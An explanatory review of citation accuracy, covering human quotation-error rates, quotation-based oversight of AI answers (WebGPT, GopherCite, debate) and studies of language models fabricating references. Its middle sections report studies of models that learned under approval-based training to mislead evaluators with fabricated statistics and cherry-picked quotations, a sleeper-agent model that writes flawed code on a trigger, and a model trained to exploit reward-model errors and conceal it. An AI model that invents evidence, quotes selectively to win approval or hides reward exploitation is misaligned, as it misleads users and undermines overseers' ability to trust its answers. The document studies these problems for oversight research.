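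Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 such studies, which had checked about 32,000 quotations. They estimate that 16.9% of quotations are wrong in some way. Major errors, where the source does not bear out the claim at all, make up 8.0% of quotations, and minor errors 7.8%. Another 5.3% are second-hand: the author cites a paper that took the fact from somewhere else. (These rates come from different subsets of the studies, so they do not add up to 16.9%.)

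In one minor error, an author wrote of "42 patients" where the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) gives an example of a major error. A study of lead in people's blood described the levels as below those usually associated with kidney failure, and cited an experiment on rats in which kidney failure had persisted after the lead in the blood had fallen to normal.

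In an earlier study, Baethge judged 21% of wrong quotations to be highly important to the paper's message and only 5% to be negligible.

The rates in the 46 studies vary widely. The average is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval from 14.1% to 20.0%, but the true rate in another comparable study would probably lie anywhere from 5% to 46% (the prediction interval). Some of this spread must come from real differences between journals and fields, and some comes from the people doing the checking. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of raters averaged 0.73 in the seven studies that reported it. In one study that reported minor errors separately, agreement on them was only 0.26.

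Another difficulty is that many studies reported how many references they had checked but not how many quotations, and authors often cite the same reference several times. If a researcher checks 100 references and finds 25 errors, the error rate appears to be 25%. But if each reference was cited 1.56 times on average, there were 156 quotations, and the error rate is 16%. Baethge and Jergas took the figure of 1.56 from the studies that reported both numbers and used it to estimate the number of quotations in 22 others.

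*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, an earlier review by the same two researchers (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), reported an error rate of 25.4%. It mostly divided by the number of references and, where possible, counted several errors for one reference. When they recalculated those 28 studies with the new denominators, the rate was 17.0%, so the drop from 25.4% to 16.9% is due to the change in method, not to more careful authors. Mogull had already made a similar correction, and his figure is lower still, partly because he left out second-hand citations where he could.

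| Review | Year | Studies | Errors divided by | All errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jergas and Baethge | 2015 | 28 | mostly references | 25.4% | 11.9% |
| Mogull | 2017 | 15 | quotations | 14.5% | about 9% |
| Baethge and Jergas | 2025 | 46 | quotations | 16.9% | 8.0% |

The correction may lower the error rates too much. The 22 studies with estimated denominators have an average error rate of 12.7%, compared with 21.5% for the other 24. If some of the 22 checked only one passage per reference, they needed no correction, and their real rates are higher. Baethge and Jergas also think their figure is more likely too low than too high.

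They found no improvement between 1984 and 2022. The estimated trend is almost exactly flat but imprecise. Its confidence interval ranges from the odds of an error falling by more than half over those 38 years to the odds roughly doubling.

Sarol, Ming and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications*, a study of how software might detect quotation errors, misreport the 25.4% figure as the share of medical articles that contain an error. It is the share of references. A typical article has dozens of references, so an error rate of 25% would leave very few articles without an error. They also credit a study, apparently Greenberg's, with showing how speculation came to be treated as fact in research on Alzheimer's disease.

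### The telephone effect

In the children's game of telephone, a message changes a little each time one player whispers it to the next. Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens (2025), in *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation*, looked for the same effect in about 13 million pairs of sentences, each consisting of a sentence that cites a paper and the closest match in that paper. Nobody could read so many, so they used trained classifiers:

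1. One program picks out sentences that report background from a single source, with the reference in brackets at the end.
2. Another picks out the sentences in the cited paper that state results or conclusions.
3. A third, trained on human ratings, compares the citing sentence with each of these. It gives a score from 1 (the information is completely different) to 5 (completely the same).
4. The highest score counts as the fidelity of the citation.

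Taking the highest score gives the citing authors the benefit of the doubt, because nobody knows which sentence they had in mind. Most scores are near 3.5, between "somewhat similar" and "mostly the same".

A low score does not prove an error. In one example, the citing authors attribute the variability of brain scans to factors such as diet and the time of day. The best match in the cited paper, with a score of 2.8, is about differences between scanners. But the cited paper may well discuss diet in a sentence that the second program did not classify as a result.

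To isolate the effect of an intermediary, meaning another paper that cites the original, Chen and colleagues assembled about 50,000 pairs of papers. Both papers in a pair cite the same claim from the same original and appeared in the same year and field, but only one also cites an intermediary. Because the claim is the same, differences in how faithfully the two papers restate it can't be due to some claims being harder to restate than others.

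Fidelity was 0.06 points lower in the papers that also cited an intermediary. This is a small effect, a little under a quarter of the standard deviation of the scores in the full dataset. Fidelity in that dataset also falls by 0.007 points for each year between the original and the citing paper, so citing an intermediary goes with about the same loss as citing a paper nine years older. Chen and colleagues also found that the less faithful the intermediary was to the original, the less faithful the later paper tended to be.

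Chen and colleagues call the design quasi-experimental because nobody assigned the intermediaries at random. Authors who cite both papers may be combining several findings in one sentence, which would lower the score even if they had read the original carefully. Citing an intermediary also doesn't prove that they read it. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* deals with authors who learn about an original from an intermediary and then cite only the original. Chen and colleagues would have put such authors in the comparison group, as if they had gone straight to the source, which would make the measured effect too small.

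The link between the intermediary's fidelity and the later paper's is weaker evidence, because the original claim also varies. Two groups of authors may both simplify a complicated claim without either having seen the other's version.

The score also measures how much the wording and content have changed, not how much the change matters. Leaving the word "hospitalized" out of a sentence about the 1980 letter would probably lower the score only slightly. An average loss of 0.06 could consist of many harmless paraphrases or include a few distortions as serious as that omission.

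### A human baseline for judging models

Testing whether a language model cites less accurately than people do means comparing its error rate with theirs, not with zero. In medical papers, about one quotation in six is wrong to some degree, and about one in twelve is seriously wrong. Other fields may not do much better. Chen and colleagues mention a study of leading psychology journals in which about 19% of 3,347 claims left out crucial nuances or misrepresented the earlier research. Sarol and colleagues found fault with 39% of 3,063 citations to 100 highly cited biomedical papers, a higher figure because they used stricter rules, which also counted second-hand citations and cases where it was unclear what the author was citing the paper for.

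A fair comparison therefore has to use the same definitions and the same denominator. Suppose a model's reports have serious errors in 12 of every 100 references. That is about the same as Baethge and Jergas's older rate for human authors, 11.9%, which was mostly per reference. It is 50% higher than their newer rate of 8.0%, but that rate is per quotation, so the two aren't comparable.

Jergas and Baethge's 2015 review left out references that the original researchers could not trace, so its error rates can't serve as a human baseline for fabricated references. The rates also describe published papers, which their authors had usually revised and reviewers had read. A model's first answer has been neither revised nor reviewed, though Baethge and Jergas's results suggest that peer review leaves many of these errors in place.

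The baseline will be hard to measure again, because any sample of newer papers will reflect both authors and their software. The quotations in the 2025 review date from 2022 or earlier, and Baethge and Jergas suspect that their estimate may be among the last that AI has barely affected.

Baethge and Jergas also warn that AI may pass on errors already in print. A model that faithfully summarises one of the four influential reviews on beta amyloid can repeat its errors, and the citation will still pass a support check against the review. To discover the problem, an overseer would have to follow the review's references back to the experiments, then search for experiments the review left out.

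## 2021 to 2024: Quotations as a way for people to check models

Checking whether a source supports an answer takes time, much of it spent finding the right passage. From 2021, AI developers tried to save people that time by having the model quote the passage next to its answer. A rater then only has to judge whether the quotation supports the answer, which most careful readers can do without knowing whether the answer is true.

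Quotations matter most in training, where raters who can't tell a true answer from a plausible one will make the model more plausible without making it more accurate. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) argue in *WebGPT* that judging how well sources support a claim is much easier than judging the claim itself, which can be technical, subjective or vague. Writing clear instructions for that task is also easier, so raters should agree more often. Without quotations, each rater would have to research the question independently.

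### WebGPT

WebGPT was a version of GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model, that answered questions with the help of a text-only web browser. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The system worked as follows:

1. The model receives the question and a written description of the current web page. It responds with a command, such as running a search, following a link or scrolling.
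2. To collect evidence, it gives a quote command followed by some words. The software saves them as a reference only if it finds them on the current page.
3. When the browsing ends, the model receives the question and the saved quotations, and writes its answer.

This rules out fabricated quotations among the references, but the model can still misreport what it has quoted. The remaining false statements were typically mistakes in paraphrasing or combining sources. Nakano and colleagues did not directly test whether WebGPT made fewer such mistakes than GPT-3, because raters had trouble spotting the subtle ones.

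The researchers first had people answer about 6,000 questions with the same browser and trained the model to imitate them. Raters then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, each with its quotations. The researchers used most of these comparisons to train a *reward model*, a program that predicts which answer a rater would prefer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. In 56% of comparisons, raters preferred its answers to those of the people who had used the browser. A separate group, who saw no references, preferred WebGPT's answers to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

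WebGPT did less well on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Its answers were true 75% of the time, but both true and informative only 54% of the time. When it was asked whether people who dream of doing something and make a wish will succeed, its answer was that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought". Nakano and colleagues give this as an example of an answer based on an unreliable source.

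The WebGPT paper also warned that its method encourages cherry-picking, because training rewards the model for quotations that raters find convincing, whether or not they fairly represent the evidence. It predicted that this would get worse with more capable models and harder questions. It also warned that citations make an answer look more authoritative, so people may rely on it too much, even if it contains fewer errors than an answer without them. A future model with more access to the web could edit Wikipedia and then quote its own edit. WebGPT could not do this, because it could only run searches and follow existing links.

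### GopherCite

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a similar system a few months later. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Software sends the question to Google Search and gives the model text from the results, so the model does not browse the web itself. The model writes an answer, followed by the title of a page and a quotation from it.

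To keep the wording exact, the software allows the model to continue a quotation only with words that come next in the source. Even without this restriction, the trained model copied passages perfectly about 75% of the time.

GopherCite writes its answer first and then produces a quotation to support it. Menick and colleagues say they did not try to ensure that the quotation reflects why the model gave its answer. Deloitte's staff followed much the same order when they used AI tools to add citations to their review, although GopherCite's quotations do exist.

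Raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply, whether the quotation supported it, and which of two answers they preferred. To count as support, the evidence "must be sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true". Raters who needed any further information, or who knew that the answer was false, were supposed to mark it as unsupported.

The best versions of GopherCite gave plausible and supported answers to 80% of 115 short factual questions and 67% of 121 questions that called for an explanation. On the factual questions, answers and evidence chosen by people scored 83.5%. The system could decline to answer when the reward model gave its best attempt a low score. When it declined about 30% of the questions, its scores on the rest rose to about 90% for factual questions and 80% for those that called for an explanation.

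Some comparisons in the study show that a quotation can be exact without supporting the answer. Menick and colleagues paired correct answers to the factual questions with a random sentence from the right Wikipedia article, and raters found only 3.5% of these pairs plausible and supported. With the article's first sentence, the figure was 19.1%. On the explanation questions, 20.7% of an untrained model's answers were rated plausible and supported, even though the software forced it to quote exactly. All these quotations were genuine, so a program checking only the wording would have passed them. The raters rejected most of them, which suggests that people notice an irrelevant quotation when it is short and they are told to judge it.

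Users who see only the quotation can't notice what it leaves out. Menick and colleagues also withheld the rest of the page from GopherCite's reward model, so that it would have the same information as a user. Users and the reward model could therefore both give full marks to a quoted sentence that the next paragraph of the source contradicts.

GopherCite also did not filter out untrustworthy websites, and it was no more truthful than earlier models on TruthfulQA. A quotation can support an answer even if it comes from a page about a fictional world. Menick and colleagues concluded that "not all claims supported by evidence are true". Like the WebGPT team, they suggested debate as a possible remedy for misleading quotations.

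### Debates with verified quotations

In a debate, two models defend opposite answers, so each has a reason to quote what the other leaves out. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about science-fiction stories. Each question had a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. The stories were typically about 7,000 tokens long (a token is a word or piece of a word). The debaters could read them, but the judges could not.

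The debaters argued for three rounds. Whenever one quoted the story, software searched the text for the same words and marked the quotation as verified or unverified. Khan and colleagues told judges to trust only verified quotations. For comparison, they also ran *consultancy*, in which one model defends an assigned answer and replies to questions. The assigned answer was wrong about half the time, and the judge did not know when. To make the comparison fair, they let a consultant write twice as much per round as a debater.

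| Judge | Question only | One model | Two opposing models | Judge reads the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

The table shows how often judges chose the correct answer. The 89% comes from an earlier study by other researchers, and Khan and colleagues expected people to do at least that well on their questions. With an opponent present, people made about half as many mistakes and did nearly as well as readers of the story.

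Khan and colleagues examined all 161 mistakes among the 953 human judgments in their main test. In 74% of the consultancies that people judged wrongly, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. Such a consultant could often quote real passages that seemed to support that answer and avoid those that refuted it. When judges asked for contrary evidence and got none, they could not tell whether none existed or the consultant was withholding it. Marking quotations as verified does not correct this weakness, which Nakano and colleagues had predicted in WebGPT.

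Debates also failed because the debater with the correct answer chose its quotations badly, which happened in 67% of the wrongly judged debates. Often the debater did not use a passage in the story that would have settled the question.

The verified quotations still mattered. When Khan and colleagues removed them and left only the models' arguments, language-model judges became less accurate, because a model defending the wrong answer could make false claims more easily. The judges did best when they saw quotations without any arguments. Of the 16 human judges who completed a questionnaire, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations. Language-model judges used quotations less carefully, sometimes accepting unverified ones despite their instructions.

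The conditions were unusually favourable to debate. One debater always defended the correct answer, and all the evidence was in a single story that both debaters had read. A question about a scientific literature may involve thousands of relevant papers, and two models with similar training may overlook the same one. Khan and colleagues leave open how well their method would work on such questions.

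### Training a model on approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied how a model's arguments change when training rewards approval. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training on human ratings.) They used questions from the same collection as Khan and colleagues, again with the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose an answer and argue for it. The people checking its arguments could read the source, but they had no verified quotations and no opponent arguing for the other answer.

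1. They took Llama 2, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it to imitate earlier answers and arguments. This was the initial model.
2. They built two reward models. One learned from human judgments in Khan and colleagues' experiments, so it was specific to the task. The other learned from ChatBotArena, a website where the public votes on which of two chatbots gave the better answer, so it was general.
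3. They trained a copy of the initial model against each reward model, adjusting it to produce arguments with higher scores.
4. They hired evaluators through Upwork, a freelancing site, to judge the arguments of the initial and the trained models without knowing which was which.

Wen and colleagues hired 45 native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. After a practice round they kept 35, dropping people who did badly and especially those who simply agreed with the model. Evaluators could see the passage and had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. They earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for an incorrect one.

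| Reward model | False positive rate, before → after | All judgments wrong, before → after | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to the task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| General | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |

Evaluators approved the trained models' answers more often, although those answers were hardly more likely to be correct. The false positive rates count only questions that both versions got wrong, so they compare how convincing each version's wrong answers were. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

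A high false positive rate makes evaluators' approval weaker evidence that an answer is correct. By Bayes' rule, approval multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by the share of correct answers that evaluators accept, divided by the false positive rate. If evaluators accepted every correct answer, the multiplier with the general reward would be 1 ÷ 0.467, or about 2.1, before training and 1 ÷ 0.702, or about 1.4, afterwards. Starting from even odds, approval can therefore raise the probability that an answer is correct to at most 68% before training and 59% afterwards.

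Between 71% and 76% of the evaluators, depending on the reward, made more mistakes with the trained model, so the result does not come from a few gullible people. They used the full three minutes for both versions, so they did not put in less effort with the trained one. But the passages average about 5,000 tokens, which is very roughly 3,700 words and takes a quarter of an hour to read. The evaluators could look up a quotation or skim for a relevant paragraph, but they could not read the whole source. The experiment therefore shows how people judge under time pressure, and readers with an hour might have done much better.

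Evaluators had to explain their decisions, and Wen and colleagues used the explanations to find out what had persuaded them. Both the initial and the trained models made up evidence, but the trained models' evidence was more convincing, while the initial model's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. In one example, the question was what would follow from redirecting funds to open-access journals, which anyone can read for free. The initial model argued vaguely for the wrong answer. The trained model gave the same answer but supported it with what Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated statistics, including an estimate, credited to named researchers, that open access would add $25.8 million a year to Australia's GDP. The evaluator agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". Software that checks quotations against the passage would catch inventions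 of this kind.

It would not catch the selective use of real text. One question asked whether the Belphins, characters in a story, were robots or an alien race. The initial and trained models both wrongly chose aliens and quoted fragments of the story as support. The evaluator who read the initial model's argument noticed that its quotation did not rule out robots. The trained model picked lines that suggested an origin beyond the stars, and its evaluator found that it "provides the evidence needed". The trained models also contradicted themselves less often, which removed one of the easiest ways to spot a bad argument.

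Wen and colleagues found a similar effect in programming. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. Training the model raised the students' false positive rate from 29.6% to 47.9%. Some of the trained model's faulty programs passed every test the students thought of, and its code was harder to read.

### What the model could read during training

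The human evaluators could see the passage, but the reward models used in training could not. A table in the paper's appendix lists the training inputs without the passage, but the paper does not discuss the omission. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found it in the code. They also found that the software gave the model being trained only the beginning of the passage. In about 86 to 88% of cases, the shortened text didn't contain enough information to answer the question, according to a GPT-4o check of the full and shortened versions.

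A model in this position usually has to guess. The reward model can't detect whether the guess is right, so only a more convincing argument can raise the score. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the original code, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as in the original experiment. They also found that the trained models had stopped choosing between the answers and gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. Even the initial model that Wen and colleagues had published chose B 88.5% of the time.

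Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, which can take in longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%. The model had learned to give correct answers when it could find them and the reward model could recognise them.

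To separate the causes, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but shortened the text again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full story explains most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so some of the original pattern must have come from the older model or its instructions. Chandna and colleagues conclude that the models had stopped exploiting the reward, but this doesn't quite follow. They define exploiting the reward as a rising score with falling accuracy, whereas Wen and colleagues mainly found that approval rose while accuracy stayed about the same. A model whose accuracy stayed near chance could still have become more persuasive, and only human evaluators could show whether it had.

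Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation. They also tested only the general reward, partly because each run needed eight powerful processors for about three days. They expect the task-specific reward to have the same flaw, and they found that the software had cut off about a third of the programming problems too. They do not dispute that training on feedback can create an incentive to mislead, but they argue that Wen and colleagues' set-up exaggerates the effect and is not the "standard RLHF pipeline" the paper describes.

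In the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model on purpose, because real raters with limited time can't check a long source for every answer. Khan and colleagues' judges had not seen the story either. Wen and colleagues added that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts and have to shorten them.

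The reply is partly convincing. Raters do often judge answers without opening the sources, and even GopherCite's reward model was given only the quotation. But GopherCite's quotations were always exact, and Khan and colleagues' judges knew which quotations were verified and often heard from an opposing debater. Wen and colleagues' reward models had none of these safeguards. It is also hard to see why a developer would train a model mostly on questions it can't answer.

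The experiment still shows that people with the source in front of them accepted many more wrong answers from the trained models, but the critique casts doubt on how often ordinary training would produce such a model. The experiment is best read as a test of an extreme case, in which the reward depends on the argument alone and the model usually can't know the answer. One commenter on the forum said that other papers already cite it as a natural example of a misbehaving model. If so, those papers have left out the conditions of the original result, as many authors did with the 1980 letter on addiction.

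### Persuasion by newer models

More recent evidence comes from models that researchers instructed to persuade, rather than models trained on approval. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of them with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The assistant always argued for the correct answer in one condition and for the wrong one in another.

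People who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow the accurate assistant 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. People who didn't get this feedback failed to learn over five conversations which kind of assistant they had. They followed the inaccurate assistant 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%, and the researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive.

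Jones and colleagues also found that arguing for the truth gave the assistant little advantage. It helped only when people were already very confident in their own answer. In Khan and colleagues' debates, by contrast, models were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and the advantage grew as the models became more skilled. Those debates included an opponent and verified quotations, which Jones and colleagues' participants did not have. This may explain the difference, though the questions and models differed too. Flattery was the strategy that most often went with successful persuasion, and checking sources would not detect it.

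These experiments test how persuasive a newer model can be, but not whether its training has made it misleading, so they don't show whether a 2026 model trained on ratings would reproduce Wen and colleagues' result. Today's models can read far longer texts than Llama 2, so it should be easier to avoid shortening the stories. But raters still have limited time, and a model that writes better can presumably find better quotations for a wrong answer.

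### Learned persuasion and intent to deceive

Wen and colleagues call the effect "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended", because the developers did not set out to make the model misleading. The term leaves open whether the model intended anything.

A model can become more misleading without intending to. Khan and colleagues showed this with their consultants. They had a model write several versions of each argument, up to 16 in most tests, and used another program to pick the most persuasive. Language-model judges then made more mistakes. The model that wrote the arguments had not changed, so the extra mistakes came from the selection. Training on approval works in a similar way, except that it also changes the model, which then produces more arguments like those that scored well. This process does not require the model to represent an answer as false or to try to give the reader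 a false belief.

The shortened stories make deceit an even less likely explanation of Wen and colleagues' results. To lie, a speaker has to believe that the statement is false. In most of the training examples, the model could not find out which answer was correct, so training rewarded convincing arguments for guesses. The model still made up evidence, but probably without knowing the correct answer. Other experiments do involve deliberate deception, but people arranged it. Khan and colleagues' consultants had read the story and had instructions to defend a wrong answer. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) reproduced a model whose developers had trained it to exploit errors in reward models and to conceal this.

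Wen and colleagues tested whether probing, a method for detecting deliberate sabotage, would also work on their programming model. Probing looks for a pattern in a model's internal activity that accompanies bad behaviour. It had worked almost perfectly on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a particular signal appeared. On Wen and colleagues' model, it did little better than chance at telling faulty programs from sound ones. The model's internal activity may have contained no sign that a program was faulty, or the probe may have looked for the wrong pattern. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

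Testing a model that can read the whole source would give better evidence of intent. Researchers could ask the model for the answer in a neutral setting, then see whether it argues for a different answer when a rater is judging it. If it did so mainly when the rater was unlikely to check, that would be hard to explain as guesswork.

Whether a model intends to mislead matters more to developers than to a rater judging one answer, who makes the same support check either way. If a model misleads people because its reward favours convincing arguments, giving the raters and the reward model better access to the evidence should help, as it did for Chandna and colleagues. But if a model deliberately hides the correct answer, the same change might only teach it to choose quotations that pass a closer check.

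## From 2022: Chatbots and research assistants invent sources and quotations

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and people who asked it for references soon found that many of those it gave did not exist. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) traces the systematic study of the problem to Walters and Wilder, who in 2023 had two OpenAI models write short literature reviews on 42 topics. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. Later models have learned more of the literature, but they still invent references when they answer without a search engine, and they make other mistakes when they use one.

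### How a model writes a reference from memory

Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, gives an example whose parts are easy to trace. Niimi asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model working without search, for recent papers on RFM analysis, a way of ranking customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. It answered with a 2010 article by Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora called "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making". The article does not exist, but several parts of the reference come from real publications. Nobody observed the model choosing them, but next-word prediction would work roughly like this:

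1. The request makes a reference the likely continuation, and references usually begin with a surname. The model picks one that fits the subject, such as Chitturi.
2. Chitturi and Raghunathan appear together in a real reference, so Raghunathan is now a likely next name.
3. The title has to suit the request. "RFM and CLV:" opens the title of a different real paper. Many phrases about customer data could follow the colon, and the model writes one of them.
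4. The journal is a real one that suits the topic. The volume, issue and page numbers only have to look right.

Each choice is reasonable given the words before it, but the program never compares the whole reference with a catalogue. The same process also produces correct references. If the training text contains a record hundreds of times, the true continuation is much more likely than any other at every step.

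Niimi tested this by asking GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 topics in computer science. Of the 100 references, 15 were entirely correct, 68 were to real papers but had some details wrong, and 17 were to papers that do not exist. Among the real papers, those with more citations had more accurate references (a correlation of 0.75), and above about 1,200 citations the model reproduced the record almost word for word. The sample is small, and citation counts only approximate how often a record appears in the training text.

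Repeating a request gives further evidence of whether a reference is real. Naser put each request to ten models three times. Of the references a model gave at least twice, 88.9% matched a real work, compared with 28.6% of those it gave only once. Of the works named by three or more models, 95.6% were real, compared with 16.5% of those named by only one. We would expect this if models recall real references and improvise the others. Agreement between models usually adds little evidence, but here it helps to show that a work exists, though nothing more, because there are so many ways to invent a title that two models rarely invent the same one.

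### Why training does not remove the habit

A model could avoid inventing references by declining to give one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why models so often guess instead. In one example, the researchers asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different fabricated titles.

Part of the explanation concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining leads to false statements even if every statement in the training text is true. They imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. The model sorts them by its own probabilities and accepts a statement if it considers it likelier than 1 ÷ E, where E is the number of plausible false statements. Then

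share of false statements it writes ≥ 2 × share it sorts wrongly − V ÷ E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements, and δ measures the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and the correct total. After pretraining, δ should be small. V ÷ E should also be small for references, because there are far more possible fake references than real ones. So if a model sorts 20% of the statements wrongly, about 40% or more of the statements it writes will be false.

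According to the theory, for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the share of false answers should be at least the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training text. Page numbers and co-authors' names are much like birthdays, because nobody can work them out from the rest of the reference.

Later training is supposed to correct these errors, but developers judge their models largely by tests that give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, more than declining to answer. Of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for declining and the tenth gave only partial credit.

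They suggest stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. If the model should answer only when its confidence is above t, the penalty is t ÷ (1 − t) points, which is 3 points for t = 75%. An answer with a probability p of being right then scores p − 3 × (1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is above 75%. A guess with a 10% chance of being right loses 2.6 points on average.

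Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on four leading models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, using 4,326 short factual questions. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. On the ordinary test, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, even though the question stated the penalty, and would have scored higher by declining every question.

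*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which presents a questionnaire on how reliable a model seems to its users, describes a mathematical proof that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues, says hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. Both can be true if the proof counts every response other than the correct answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues count declining as valid, so by their definition a model that always declined would make no errors, though it would be useless.

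*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one. Training on their approval would then encourage invention even without right-or-wrong tests. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) looked for signs of this effect in references. (Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is meant to measure.) Naboulsi gave the same 900 questions about law, medicine and science to twelve published versions of openly available models, ranging from raw text predictors to finished chatbots.

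| Versions | Answers with a false citation, plain question | Answers with a false citation, when asked for sources |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Further training | 34.2% | 73.7% |

Raw models hardly cite anything, even when asked, so the low rates in the top row do not show that they are careful. The increase in the bottom row is more informative, and Naboulsi checked that longer answers alone did not explain it. Asking for a long answer without mentioning sources produced a rate 28 points lower than asking for citations. But the answers to the request for citations also contained more citations, so each answer had more chances to include a false one.

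After further training, the rate rose about as much for well-known works as for real but obscure ones. Naboulsi had predicted a larger rise for the obscure works, where a model is most likely to bluff. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven. A model that has only learned to follow instructions will also produce two references when asked for two. To settle the question, someone would have to change the reward during training and see whether the rate changes.

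When Naboulsi wrote in the prompt that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, the share of answers with any citation fell from about two thirds to 32%.

### Twenty-six models and 69 missing references

The most detailed recent measurements come from Topaz and colleagues, who tested models released between March 2023 and May 2026. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers and removed one reference from each. The removed reference was fabricated in 50 passages and real in the other 19. The models had to supply the missing reference's title, authors, journal, year and an identifier without web search. The researchers searched four catalogues for each title and checked near matches by hand.

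They classified 24,518 answers. The title matched no paper in 55.4% of them. Another 30.9% named a real paper with a working identifier, and 12.0% named a real paper without one. The models declined in the remaining 1.7%. The five models released in 2026 did better, but they fabricated 35.3% of their references and got every detail right in only 31.8%. Newer models may have an advantage because their training text is more recent.

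Fabrication ranged from 10.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model from the French company Mistral. Whenever a developer had supplied models of different sizes, the smallest named the fewest real papers with working identifiers. The pooled 55.4% therefore depends heavily on how many small models were in the sample, and is a poor guide to how often any particular chatbot fabricates.

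Claude Opus 4.8's fabrication rate was low mostly because it declined 52.1% of requests. It made up 21.3% of the references it did give, compared with 13.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which hardly ever declined.

Whether Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.8 is more useful depends on how much harm a false reference does. Out of 100 requests, Sonnet 4.5 named a real paper about 85 times and an invented one about 13.0 times, while Opus 4.8 named a real paper about 38 times and an invented one about 10.2 times. If a real paper earns one point, Opus 4.8 scores higher only if an invented one loses more than about 17. This comparison probably undervalues declining to name a paper, because Topaz and colleagues did not check whether the real papers supported the passages. Most of the passages had carried an invented reference in print, so some of their claims may have no real source, in which case declining is the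 right answer.

A model may name a real paper but list the wrong authors. The last two columns of the table show how much the better models differ in this.

| Model | Real paper with working identifier | Authors correct, among those papers | Everything correct, among all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |

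Across all 26 models, references to real papers with working identifiers had the right journal 97.1% of the time and the right year 95.8% of the time, but the right authors only 51.7% of the time. Usually the first author was correct and the model had invented the others. Author lists were wrong more often partly because most contain several names, and a single wrong name makes the whole list wrong. A model that recalled each of four names correctly 85% of the time would get the whole list right only 52% of the time.

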